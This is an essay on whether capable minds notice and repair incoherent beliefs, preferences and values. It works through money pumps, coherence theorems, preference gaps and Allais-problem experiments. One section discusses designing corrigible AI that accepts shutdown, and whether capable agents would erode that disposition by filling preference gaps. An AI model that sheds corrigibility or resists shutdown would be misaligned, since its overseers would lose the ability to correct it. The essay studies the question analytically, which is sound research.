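# Whether capable minds detect and correct incoherence in their own reasoning

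## What it would take for a mind to correct its own incoherence

A mind is coherent when its beliefs, preferences or values fit together under some stated rule, such as one that forbids contradictions or circular preferences. People and computer programs often break these rules. A mind corrects itself when it finds an incoherence and fixes it, rather than being changed by a trainer or driven out by a competitor.

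Self-correction matters in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, because of a recurring argument. The argument is that a learning system capable of original science should also be able to notice when two parts of its own thinking conflict, and that it will then repair them, so neither its errors nor its badly fitted values can last. Some readers find this comforting because mistakes would be corrected. Others find it alarming because half-formed, conflicting goals would become a single goal that the system pursues efficiently. Both readings combine three questions that can have different answers: whether a mind detects its conflicts, whether it removes them, and whether what remains is true or good.

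### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong version of the claim is that capable systems end up coherent, while the weak version is only that capability creates some pressure towards coherence, of unknown size.

Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, comes nearest to the strong form. It starts from the losses that incoherence causes. In a money pump, for example, an agent with circular preferences pays for a series of swaps that brings it back to where it began. Any process that selects strongly for good results, whether the agent's own effort or its training, should remove such losses where a better alternative takes little computation to find. If a human can predict an incoherence in advance, an advanced agent can find it too, and if it is big enough for the human to care about, it probably does the agent enough harm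 to be worth fixing.

It follows only that humans will not be able to point to a specific incoherence in an advanced agent beforehand, which is a narrower claim than "advanced agents are coherent". Arbital concedes that perfect coherence takes more computation than any finite agent has, and it leaves open several ways the claim could fail. Some incoherences may do no damage and so not be worth removing. Something better than probability theory and decision theory may exist. And a developer might get a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on enormous amounts of computing power, while preventing the system from changing itself.

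*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, presents the weak form. Its primary author, Katja Grace, finds a non-zero pressure towards coherence but allows that it may act "so weakly as to be often irrelevant". That claim is hard to refute, but it predicts very little. Grace's companion essay, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), observes that the pressure has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, though she adds that computers have quickly done some things that took humans about that long. She writes that the pressure operates on creatures that have (or whose creators have) "machinery for noticing their incoherence, caring about it, and making changes". Most of the disagreement between the strong claim and the weak one is about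 that machinery.

### Three small examples

Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.7 to rain tomorrow and 0.5 to no rain. These beliefs are incoherent because the probabilities sum to 1.2 instead of 1.

AI Impacts illustrates incoherent preferences with an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. No ranking from best to worst is consistent with all three preferences.

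Values conflict when a general principle meets a firm judgement about a case. Someone holds that lying is always wrong, and is also certain that it would be right to lie to a murderer who asks where a friend is hiding. One of the two has to give, or the principle needs an exception. (Philosophers call the state in which principles and judgements have come to agree reflective equilibrium.)

### Six steps from conflict to repair

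For a mind to mend any of these by itself, six things have to happen.

1. Two of its representations (beliefs, preferences, principles) bear on one question.
2. Both come into use together.
3. The conflict registers as a problem.
4. The mind has a reason to remove it.
5. The mind is able to revise at least one of the two.
6. The revisions settle down.

A mind can reconcile two conflicting things only if it contains both, and behaviour alone cannot establish that it does. The AI researcher Rohin Shah has argued, as others did before him, that any behaviour maximises expected utility (the sum of the values an agent gives to possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability) for some choice of values. A creature twitching on the ground, for example, may want exactly those twitches. Grace replies that incoherence lies in the inner parts. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One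 couple is happy to sit there, while the other is stuck because one partner wants the mountains and the other wants the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but only the second contains a conflict that could eventually lead it to move. The reply works for creatures that have something like preferences inside, but on this account a system with only habits has no incoherent preferences to correct.

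Using both representations at once is harder than it sounds. In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) describe a man who can immediately say that Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H, but struggles when asked who lives in 23-H. He has the information for one purpose but not for the other. They also ask for an English word ending in "MT", which most readers have to search for even though they know how to spell "dreamt".

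The same thing happens with beliefs that contradict each other. Sommer and Lombrozo (2025), in *Do Whales Have Hair?*, gave 500 American adults sets of three linked questions, such as whether whales have hair, whether whales are mammals, and whether all mammals have hair. When the order of the questions brought the relevant knowledge to mind first, 8% of people gave inconsistent answers, compared with 20.5% in the reverse order.

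*The Fragmentation of Belief* (Bendaña and Mandelbaum, 2021) defends the view that minds leave inconsistencies uncorrected because memory stores beliefs in separate compartments and checks for consistency only within each. Sommer and Lombrozo think the inconsistencies can be explained without compartments, because no realistic mind could check all its beliefs against each other. Checking pairs would not be enough. In the whale case, "whales have no hair", "whales are mammals" and "all mammals have hair" are compatible in any pair, and only the three together clash. A mind with 1,000 beliefs has 499,500 pairs to check and more than 166 million triples. A machine with a different memory might escape the problem if compartments cause it, but if the cause is the amount of checking required, greater capability helps while also tending to bring more beliefs to check.

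A mind may also miss a conflict between judgments it makes at different times. In an example from Arbital, an agent that considers theorem A alone may think it unlikely. Asked later about A together with lemma B, which is useful in proving A, the agent sees how the proof would go and gives the pair a higher probability than it gave A, although a conjunction can never be more probable than one of its parts. An observer with a record of both estimates could spot the error, but an agent that keeps no record has nothing to compare. Some apparent conflicts are false alarms, and a mind that revised its beliefs to remove all of them would discard sound ones. For example, people will agree that all ducks lay eggs and that male ducks do not, but Sommer and Lombrozo found that most of those who gave inconsistent answers of this sort attributed them to how they had read the question.

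A mind also needs a motive to correct its incoherence. AI Impacts requires that the likely loss be large enough for the agent to give the problem priority, and that the agent respond to the loss by wanting to become coherent. The agent could instead conclude that losing the money was good, since each exchange along the way was good. Grace leaves open whether a truly incoherent creature should want to reform by its own lights. Fragmented beliefs may even be useful. The philosopher Andy Egan, in *Seeing and believing*, questions the assumption that people would be better off with a single unified system of belief. As Elga and Rayo describe his suggestion, a creature whose senses are unreliable but immediately produce belief may be unable to do without some fragmentation. Fragmentation would confine the damage from a mistaken glimpse to one part of the creature's beliefs.

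An agent with a motive to correct its incoherence may still be unable to do so. It may have no access to the part of itself that needs changing, or its makers may have blocked that access deliberately, as in Arbital's case of a system that cannot modify itself.

Even a mind that can revise its preferences may never make them coherent. For example, the agent with circular fruit preferences might also prefer quince to fig and fig to apple. It notices the circle of apple, pear and quince, and breaks it by reversing its choice between quince and apple. This creates a new circle, because it now prefers apple to quince, quince to fig and fig to apple. Reversing the same choice again restores the old circle, and the agent can alternate between the two indefinitely. It would have reached a stable order (pear, quince, fig, apple) if it had reversed its choice between apple and pear instead. Grace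 thinks that where a creature ends up depends on what its preferences are made of, what detects the problems and how it resolves them. She doubts that there is one right way to correct incoherent preferences.

### Why coherence is neither truth nor goodness

Suppose that all six steps succeed. The result is a mind at peace with itself, which may still be wrong about nearly everything.

Checking the parts of a story against one another cannot show that it is false if the parts are consistent. This point goes back to an objection that Bertrand Russell raised in 1907. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* illustrates it with the sentence "Jane Austen was hanged for murder", which coheres with some set of propositions. A story that supplied a victim, a trial, an unwavering witness and a grave in the prison yard could be free of contradiction, but it would still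 be false.

Requiring more than consistency does not remove the difficulty. The philosopher C. I. Lewis required that each statement in a set become more probable if the rest are assumed true. Erik Olsson illustrates this requirement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* with three statements: John was at the scene of the robbery, John owns a gun of the type the robber used, and John paid a large sum into his bank the next day. The statements support one another, but John may still have been at home all evening, have a license for the gun, and have got the money by selling his car.

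Olsson describes two standard objections to treating coherence as a sign of truth. A system of beliefs can be coherent without any contact with the world, and any coherent system could have equally coherent rivals that contradict it. Most influential coherence theorists respond by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience, which concedes that coherence alone is not enough. Coherence helps a mind whose observations are mostly sound, because the belief that doesn't fit is then usually the mistake. But when most of a mind's beliefs are false and support one another, the belief that doesn't fit may be the true one, and dropping it would then make the mind more coherent but less accurate.

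The rain forecast shows that a rule requiring only that probabilities sum to 1 permits some corrections that improve accuracy and others that can reduce it. With 0.7 for rain and 0.5 for no rain, the forecaster's squared error is 0.34 if it rains and 0.74 if it stays dry. Changing the forecast to 0.6 and 0.4 reduces the error slightly in both cases, to 0.32 and 0.72. Changing it to 0.5 and 0.5 makes it just as coherent, but raises the error to 0.50 if it rains.

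Even a mind that corrected its own incoherence would not necessarily be good. Grace, restating Shah's point, says that rationality does not tell an agent what to want. The man who believes that lying is always wrong can restore consistency by giving up his judgement that it is right to lie to the murderer, and then he will tell the murderer where his friend is. Grace guesses that a creature that reforms itself ends up much as it began, but less conflicted and wasting less effort on working against itself. If its original aims were bad, this makes matters worse.

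### Three routes to coherence

Grace describes three ways the disadvantages of incoherence could change what kinds of agent exist. An incoherent agent may reform itself. The process that produces the agent, either deliberate design or selection for success, may make it more coherent. Or coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones.

One of her examples can illustrate all three. A program called Assistant-Bot buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for evening access only, when the original membership was $5. Assistant-Bot might notice that it is giving away money for nothing and change how it weighs the offers. Its makers might see the bills and retrain it. Or its customers might leave for a rival assistant that does not do this. In all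 three cases the assistants in use a year later are more coherent, but only in the first did an assistant correct itself.

Grace concentrates on self-reform and expects the other two routes to be similar. That is reasonable for her purpose of predicting how agents will behave, but less reasonable for asking whether minds detect their own conflicts. An assistant that makes sensible choices about gym memberships because it was retrained may have no mechanism for finding conflicts, and it may make the same mistakes as before when given a kind of offer that the training didn't cover. A system's coherence is therefore weak evidence that it corrects itself. Better evidence would be a conflict that arises inside a system and then disappears without outside intervention.

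### Three places to correct a language model

For language models, the programs behind chatbots, where a correction is stored also matters. Training adjusts a model's weights, which are numbers that normally stay fixed while people use the model. A correction made to the weights during training affects every later conversation, but it usually comes from outside, since the trainers or their grading software determine what counts as an error. It would be self-correction only if the model itself had identified the conflict and supplied the revision.

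Many models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and a model can contradict itself in one line and correct the error a few lines later. This can be genuine self-correction, but it may not last. The weights have not changed, so the next conversation starts from the same dispositions and may run into the same conflict.

A lasting memory or prompt falls between these. It is a file of notes that software feeds back to the model at the start of later sessions. A correction kept there carries over to those sessions if the note reaches the model and the model acts on it. The old tendency remains in the weights, so the note and the weights are two representations bearing on the same question.

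Training can also instil the habit of checking. *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop* contrasts an explicit thought, such as a reminder to double-check the logic before answering, with the automatic skill it becomes through repetition. The automatic skill is faster, more compressed and harder to notice. A model could therefore learn in training to correct itself, and then do so within a chain of reasoning without any visible sign. Testing whether a particular conflict has gone for good requires asking the question again in a new conversation, with the notes removed.

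## An agent with circular preferences

Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple, and will pay a dollar to act on any of these preferences. It starts with an apple and $100. A trader offers it a quince for the apple and a dollar, and it accepts. He then offers a pear for the quince and a dollar, then an apple for the pear and a dollar, and the agent accepts both offers. It now has an apple again, and $97. After 33 rounds of these three trades, it has an apple and $1.

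This is a money pump. Each round is a dominated strategy, meaning that another option available to the agent would have been better in some respect it cares about and worse in none. Here the better option was to refuse all three offers and keep the $3.

The agent loses money partly because it considers each offer alone. If it knows that the three offers are coming, and that each depends on its accepting the one before, it can reason backwards. Once it holds the pear, it will pay for the apple, so accepting the pear means ending with an apple and $97. It would rather stop at the quince with $99. So it buys the quince and refuses the pear, and the money pump fails.

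Foresight doesn't protect the agent from every trader, though. Suppose it has no fruit, and a trader offers it an apple for a dollar. If it declines, he will offer a free pear, and if it declines that too, he will let it choose between a free quince and a free apple. The agent predicts that it would take the quince at the last step, and so would take the pear at the step before. At the first step, it is therefore choosing between a free pear and an apple for a dollar, and it prefers the apple even at that price. It pays a dollar for an apple that it could have had for nothing by declining twice and then choosing it.

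### What the theorems prove

Writers on alignment often trace such examples to a family of "coherence theorems". The best known comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who in the 1940s studied agents that choose between lotteries, meaning lists of outcomes with a probability for each. They set four conditions on the agent's preferences:

- Completeness: for any lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X.
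- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a given chance of X (with Z otherwise) to the same chance of Y (with Z otherwise).
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of them is worse.

They proved that an agent meets all four conditions exactly when one can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. No such numbers exist for the fruit agent, because the apple would need a higher number than the pear, the pear a higher number than the quince, and the quince a higher number than the apple.

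The theorem doesn't mention traders or losses, so showing that violating a condition leads to a loss takes a separate argument for each condition. Arbital gives one for Independence. Suppose an agent prefers a sure $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million (a pattern that many people show in the Allais problem). The second pair of gambles is the first pair with only a 10% chance of getting to play. A switch set to A gives the agent the 10% chance of $1 million, and setting B gives it the 9% chance of $5 million. The agent pays a cent to move the switch from A to B. Someone then rolls a ten-sided die, and unless it shows a nine, the agent gets nothing under either setting. If it does show a nine, the agent now has a choice between a sure $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, so it pays another cent to move the switch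 back to A.

The corresponding results for beliefs do involve losses. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. The forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.7 and no rain 0.5 should be willing to pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. He pays $1.20 for the pair and collects $1 whether or not it rains. The theorem is that a bookmaker can guarantee someone a loss in this way if and only if that person's probabilities break the rules of probability. It assumes that the person will buy or sell each ticket at the price their probability implies, regardless of the other tickets they hold. It places no limits on what the person wants, so someone whose probabilities follow the rules can still have circular preferences about fruit.

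The Complete Class Theorem does connect dominated strategies with expected utility, but it assumes Completeness and Transitivity. The philosopher Elliott Thornley concludes that there are no coherence theorems, if the phrase means proofs that any agent who can't be described as maximising expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies. The dispute is partly about terminology, since some people use "coherence theorem" for any result linking the absence of some kind of loss to some kind of consistency, and the Dutch book theorem is one. But Thornley is right that the stronger claim needs money-pump arguments, and that these need assumptions about how the agent chooses.

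### From losses to coherent agents

Even a perfect theorem about what incoherent agents lose would not predict which agents will exist. The alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes that prediction in an argument presented on Arbital. His example is an agent that pays $50 for a taxi from Berkeley to San Francisco, $50 to go on to San Jose, and $50 to return to Berkeley, because it prefers each city to the one before. The agent could see that something has gone wrong without knowing any decision theory, just by noticing that it has spent $150 and is back in Berkeley. Its programmers could notice the same thing, and a training process that rewards good results would favour policies that skip the trip. Yudkowsky expects the waste to disappear in each case.

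Arbital allows for a loophole in which a process powerful enough to produce a very capable agent fails to remove one kind of incoherence. The agent would also have to miss this incoherence when improving itself, since otherwise it would later remove it.

The inference is strongest for cases like the taxi rides, where the waste is obvious and staying put is free. But an agent can stop the waste without changing the preferences that caused it. An agent that adopts the rule "never take more than two taxis in a day" will stop going in circles but still prefer San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. Arbital says the argument takes an "implicit step" from the absence of visible, damaging incoherence to treating the agent as coherent, and accepts that the argument would have a hole if that step failed. It also advises developers against safety plans that depend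 on an advanced agent being coherent.

### Could any behaviour count as incoherent?

Rohin Shah's point that any behaviour maximises expected utility for some choice of values covers the fruit agent too. Let h be everything that has happened so far, let a be an action, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent in fact does a after h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent scores 99 over the 99 trades of the money pump, and it would have scored less by refusing any of them. In setting out Shah's case, Grace gives the more everyday example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveler has spent money to end up where she started, but the airline hasn't exploited her if she wanted a few days in Paris.

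Shah doesn't deny that people will probably build AI systems with goals, but he argues that this prediction has to rest on facts about people and how they build things, because it doesn't follow from the mathematics. His critics often reply with such a fact, that training usually grades a system on later outcomes. A system that wanted to go round in circles for its own sake would get poor grades, so training would tend to eliminate the strange utility functions that Shah's construction needs. This is a good reply about what trained systems will be like, but it gives no reason to think that the systems would eliminate those preferences themselves.

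Grace points out that Shah's argument is about what is logically possible, whereas predictions are about what is likely. Coherence could make some behaviour much more common without making any behaviour impossible. She also replies that incoherence lies in an agent's inner parts, so an observer cannot remove it by inventing a utility function that makes the agent look coherent.

Grace's example is Assistant-Bot, the program that starts with a $5 gym membership and ends up paying $6 for evenings only. If it just likes agreeing to things or talking to the gym's sales program, it has done well. But suppose it wants its user to have a membership, a better membership, and money, and weighs these differently from one offer to the next. When it pays $2 a week more for morning classes, it treats them as worth at least $2. When it then gives up all access outside the evenings, including those classes,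 to save $1 a week, it treats everything it gave up as worth no more than $1. In that case, Grace argues, its preference for money over nothing gives it a reason to change its policy, and the natural way to do so is to make its weights consistent across offers.

By the same reasoning, some odd preferences give the agent itself no reason to change them. An agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days has strange tastes, but they don't conflict. Its owner might refuse to pay $13 for a red ball on any day and then find that the agent has bought one for $15 because it was Tuesday. That would give the owner a reason to change the agent.

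The weak point in Grace's answer is that she has no account of what an inner preference is. In a footnote, she suggests that having one depends on something like whether part of the agent tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. This is again a test of behaviour, though a better one than a single sequence of purchases, because it covers what Assistant-Bot would do if the offers came in another order or someone showed it the total bill. If nobody can interpret a machine's workings, it may still be hard to tell whether it has an inner conflict or only a complicated taste.

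### Preferences with gaps

Thornley's main challenge concerns Completeness. An agent can lack a preference between two things in two ways. It may be indifferent, in which case any small bonus will settle its choice, so between two $10 notes it will take the one that comes with an extra cent. Or it may have a gap in its preferences, which a small bonus doesn't close. Someone who can't choose between a week in the mountains and a week by the sea may be just as undecided after the mountain hotel takes $10 off the bill. No utility function fits her preferences, because if the two holidays had equal utility, the discount would have made her prefer the mountains.

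Gaps in her preferences seem to make her easy to exploit. Suppose she has booked the mountains with the discount, and a travel agent offers to swap the booking for the sea. She has no preference, so she may accept. He then offers the mountains without the discount, and she may accept again. If she does, she has lost $10 and gained nothing.

Thornley's solution is for the agent never to choose an option worse than one she turned down earlier. She has turned down the discounted mountain holiday, so she refuses the full-price one and goes to the sea. She loses nothing by following this rule, because she had no preference between the sea and the full-price mountain holiday.

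Thornley shows that the rule never forces an agent to act against a preference, as long as the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. It prefers B to C, but B is worse than A, so the rule makes it take C. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. An agent that could see ahead would not have turned down A for a choice between two worse options, so it would never face this conflict.

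An agent with circular preferences can't escape the pump as easily. Once the fruit agent has swapped its apple for a quince, under the rule it must refuse the pear, because it likes a pear less than the apple it gave up. Refusing stops the pump, but the agent prefers the pear to the quince, so it has to override one of its own preferences.

The question matters in practice because Thornley wants to use gaps to design AI systems that are corrigible, meaning disposed to accept correction or shutdown by the people responsible for them. If capable agents tend to fill their gaps, the design may not last. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that capable agents will fill them, though Wentworth had claimed the opposite four years earlier.

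In their example, two friends, John and David, share one pizza, and each can veto any change of topping. The friends value the toppings as follows.

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

As a pair, John and David prefer pepperoni to mushroom, since each of them does. They have no joint preference between anchovy and pepperoni, or between anchovy and mushroom. John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom. They would do better with a contract in which each gives up a veto.

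Suppose they get one offer an evening for 100 evenings. On 20 evenings they have mushroom and the offer is anchovy, and on 40 they have anchovy and the offer is pepperoni. If both give up their vetoes, John gains 60 points in total and David gains nothing, because he loses too much anchovy. So they let a coin toss at the signing decide whether David gives up his veto. On average, 20 evenings change from mushroom to anchovy and 20 from anchovy to pepperoni, so the amount of anchovy stays the same and 20 evenings of mushroom in effect become pepperoni. Each man expects to gain 20 points. Wentworth and Lorell generalise this into a claim that such gaps are unstable. An agent that has them can do better, by its own original preferences, if it commits to filling them, and it can keep improving in this way until a utility function describes it.

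In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replies that John and David only need the contract because they judge each offer without looking ahead. He proposes the Caprice Rule, which forbids a series of trades if another available series is at least as good on every one of the agent's scales and better on one. If John and David know that a pepperoni offer will follow, they accept the anchovy to get to the pepperoni, without deciding how anchovy compares with the other two. If they can't look ahead, they never learn what they missed. Thornley compares this loss, which is real but gives them no reason to change, to not buying a lottery ticket that would have won.

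Wentworth answers that most real agents are in neither position. An agent can think about the future without knowing which offers it will get. When someone offers John and David anchovy, for example, they don't know whether they will be offered pepperoni later. I think this is the strongest point in favour of the contract, because very few agents have a list of all their future trades.

 

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that, oddly, John and David think ahead when they sign the contract but stop thinking ahead when they trade. They suggest that this fits cases where a designer, evolution or a training process sets an agent's preferences beforehand and the agent then acts on them without much foresight. In such cases the designer or process fills the gaps, rather than the agent. Thornley concedes that an agent with gaps may have no reason to keep them, since filling one need not lead it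 to do anything it now disprefers. He calls this a serious limitation of his proposal for shutdown.

### Would the agent want to change?

The fruit agent's circular preferences are a plainer fault than a gap, but it still isn't obvious that the agent should want to correct them. After one round of the pump, the trader could point out that the agent has the same apple and $3 less. The agent could reply that it preferred a quince and $99 to an apple and $100, a pear and $98 to the quince and $99, and an apple and $97 to the pear and $98. By its own preferences, every trade was an improvement. Only the direct comparison between the first position and the last favors the first, and coherence alone does not require the agent to trust that comparison over the other three.

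Arbital deals with this by assuming that the taxi passenger has a coherent preference for money alongside its incoherent preference for places. That gives the agent a standard for judging the whole trip, but it still has to consider the trip as a whole. One commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* doubts that a short-sighted agent with circular preferences would care about its losses, because each trade satisfies the preference it has at the time. The commenter would expect such an agent to change only if something outside it penalised the losses. So the fruit agent has a reason, by its own standards, to reform if it can compare whole courses of action and if its liking for money is more settled than its tastes in fruit. Many agents might meet both conditions, but a money pump does not cause an agent to meet them.

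Suppose that it does want consistent tastes. What should it change? If an agent's price for a red ball wanders between ten and fifteen blue balls, Grace thinks it more likely to settle on twelve than to develop a passion for riding dolphins. That is plausible for a price, which has a middle to settle on. A circle has no middle. The fruit agent can break it by reversing any one of its three preferences, and each repair gives a different favourite:

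- if it reverses apple over pear, the order is pear, quince, apple;
- if it reverses pear over quince, the order is quince, apple, pear;
- if it reverses quince over apple, the order is apple, pear, quince.

Knowing how strong the preferences are helps, but it can still leave more than one sensible way to correct them. Suppose the agent would pay up to $7 for an apple instead of a pear, $3 for a pear instead of a quince, and $2 for a quince instead of an apple. One method is to drop the weakest preference, which gives the order apple, pear, quince. Another is to spread the correction evenly. The three amounts add up to $12 round the circle, where consistent values would add up to zero, so the agent subtracts $4 from each. An apple is then worth $3 more than a pear, a pear $1 less than a quince, and a quince $2 less than an apple, which gives the order apple, quince, pear. Both methods stop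 the pump and put the apple first, but they order the other two fruits differently, and the agent's original preferences don't determine which method to use.

The strength of the pressure to reform is an empirical question. Grace concedes that this pressure has not made humans coherent, but notes that other pressures may have worked against it. For example, hypocrisy can benefit social animals, so people whose choices didn't match their stated principles may have done better than those who made them match. The pressure also depends on how difficult reform is. A creature that can't easily inspect and change its own preferences may be better off losing the occasional dollar.

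## People shown their own inconsistencies

Most people never meet a trader who exploits their inconsistent preferences, so economists and psychologists have tested more directly whether people want to correct them. They find people breaking a rule of coherent choice, point out the conflict, and record what those people change. The best-known test uses a problem that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in 1952.

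### The Allais problem

In the dollar version that *The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox* gives, a person makes two separate choices. The first is between

- 1A: $1 million for sure
- 1B: a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

The second is between

- 2A: an 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing
- 2B: a 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.

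Many people choose 1A and 2B. They don't want to risk a sure million, but when they will probably win nothing either way, they give up a percentage point of winning probability for a prize five times as large.

This pair of choices breaks expected utility whatever the person thinks money is worth. Let U(0), U(1) and U(5) be the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Choosing 1A over 1B means that

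U(1) > 0.10 U(5) + 0.89 U(1) + 0.01 U(0).

Subtracting 0.89 U(1) from both sides leaves

0.11 U(1) > 0.10 U(5) + 0.01 U(0).

Choosing 2B over 2A means that

0.10 U(5) + 0.90 U(0) > 0.11 U(1) + 0.89 U(0),

and subtracting 0.89 U(0) from both sides leaves

0.10 U(5) + 0.01 U(0) > 0.11 U(1).

This is the reverse of the first result, so no utilities can satisfy both.

*The Allais paradox* (Mongin, 2019) reports that 46% of the people Allais polled in 1952 violated expected utility theory on this problem. In five experiments from 1968 to 1979, the figure ranged from 27% to 61%, with most results in the lower half of that range.

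### How Savage changed his answer

The American statistician Leonard Savage gave the common answers, although he was then building a theory of rational choice that forbids them. According to The Big Questions' *the noble savage* (2010), Allais announced that Savage had to give up his axioms or admit that he was irrational. Savage thought about it and changed his second answer from 2B to 2A.

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage explained the change by imagining a draw from 100 numbered tickets. With the dollar prizes above, the tickets pay as follows.

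| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 1B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| 2A | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| 2B | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

If the ticket drawn is from 12 to 100, 1A pays the same as 1B, and 2A pays the same as 2B. The choice only matters for tickets 1 to 11, where both problems offer the same choice between a sure $1 million and ten chances in eleven of $5 million. Savage found that he preferred the sure million, so he chose 2A.

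He wrote that he had "corrected an error" by reversing his preference, and compared himself to a man buying a car for $2,134.56. The man is tempted to add a radio, bringing the bill to $2,228.41, because the difference looks trivial beside the price of the car. Then he realises that he would never pay $93.85 for a radio if he already owned the car.

Once Allais had pointed out the conflict, Savage corrected himself in the full sense. He saw why his answers clashed, wanted to remove the clash, and did. But his theory required only that the two answers be consistent. Choosing 1B and 2B would have been just as coherent, and he chose 1A and 2A because he felt surer of 1A. He also had a strong motive to blame his answer rather than his theory.

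Allais did not think the usual answers were a mistake. Mongin argues that Allais meant the problem as a claim about how a rational and prudent person may choose, and that later economists turned it into a claim about how people happen to behave. One common defence of the usual answers is that ticket 1 has different results under 1B and 2B. Someone who draws it under 1B gets nothing after turning down a sure million, which is worse than getting nothing in a lottery she would probably have lost anyway. Suppose that nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million has 1, $5 million has 1.2, and nothing after refusing a sure million has −2. Then 1A has an expected utility of 1 against 0.99 for 1B, and 2B has 0.12 against 0.11 for 2A, so choosing 1A and 2B is consistent. But an observer who may redescribe outcomes freely can make almost any choices look coherent, as Shah showed in an argument about utility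 functions, so the defence helps only if the person really does mind the difference.

So the same two answers may be a mistake by one person and a considered policy for another, and experimenters have to find out which.

### Asking people to think again

Kenneth MacCrimmon (1968) gave business people a version of the Allais problem as part of an experiment on five rules of choice. After they had chosen, he showed them two written answers that he said came from earlier participants. One defended choices that fit expected utility, using an argument like Savage's. The other defended the Allais pair by appealing to the value of certainty. The business people wrote down which answer they preferred and why, then repeated the process twice with small variations. MacCrimmon then interviewed each one in person to check that they had understood and to discuss the arguments.

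According to Mongin, MacCrimmon reported a shift towards the axiom in the interviews. Mongin complains that MacCrimmon did not say how many of those who shifted had brought their choices into line with their own reasons. The interviews are also a problem because an expert who explains a rule face to face can easily persuade people of it while meaning only to clarify it, and people who have just learned that their answers break a rule of rational decision may change them out of embarrassment.

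In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky used written arguments instead of an interview. They had 29 students choose, read an argument against their choices, and choose again. In the final round, 17 of the 29 still gave the Allais answers, which violate Savage's axiom. If students had mainly wanted to please the experimenters, most of those who had violated the axiom should have switched after reading the argument. Yet the result doesn't prove that the students had weighed Savage's argument and rejected it. Some may not have followed it, the sums of money were imaginary, and 29 is a small sample.

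A second experiment by Slovic and Tversky makes the first harder to interpret. They asked new students to rate how convincing each argument was before making any choices. The students' ratings tended to favour Allais, but their choices then mostly followed expected utility, which was a new inconsistency.

MacCrimmon also specified which events would lead to which prize, as Savage's tickets do, while Slovic and Tversky gave only the probabilities. Tickets make it easy to see what two lotteries share. Mongin thinks that Slovic and Tversky's return to bare probabilities could have pushed the final choices towards Allais.

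### Choosing the rule first

These experiments leave it unclear whether the people who broke the rule had ever accepted it. If they hadn't, they had no conflict of their own to correct. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) addressed this by asking people to choose rules before they chose lotteries. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, a 2026 working paper, treats this as one of two main approaches. The other is to confront people directly after they have chosen.

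Their subjects were 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, who played for up to $30. The experimenters showed them rules as diagrams of coloured circles, each standing for an unknown lottery. For each rule, subjects said whether they wanted it to determine a later decision or would rather decide themselves. Then they made 33 choices between lotteries, which the experimenters had picked to provoke violations. Whenever a subject's choices broke a rule the subject had selected, a screen showed the two side by side, with an explanation of how they differed. Subjects could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

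Six of the rules were standard axioms. Two of them were the Transitivity and Independence conditions from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The other four were:

- Irrelevant alternatives: if you pick A from A, B and C, pick A from A and B.
- Consistency: if you pick A over B once, do so again.
- Branch independence: if two lotteries share a part, replacing that part in both should not change which one you pick.
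- Dominance: pick the lottery that gives the better chance of winning more than any given sum.

Between 82% and 90% of subjects selected each rule, but selecting a rule did not help people follow it. Subjects broke rules they had selected 30% of the time and rules they had not selected 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

The table shows how people handled the 468 conflicts between a selected rule and their own choices. In the remaining few percent of conflicts, they made some other change, such as changing a choice to another that still broke the rule.

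| Rule | Conflicts | Changed the choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
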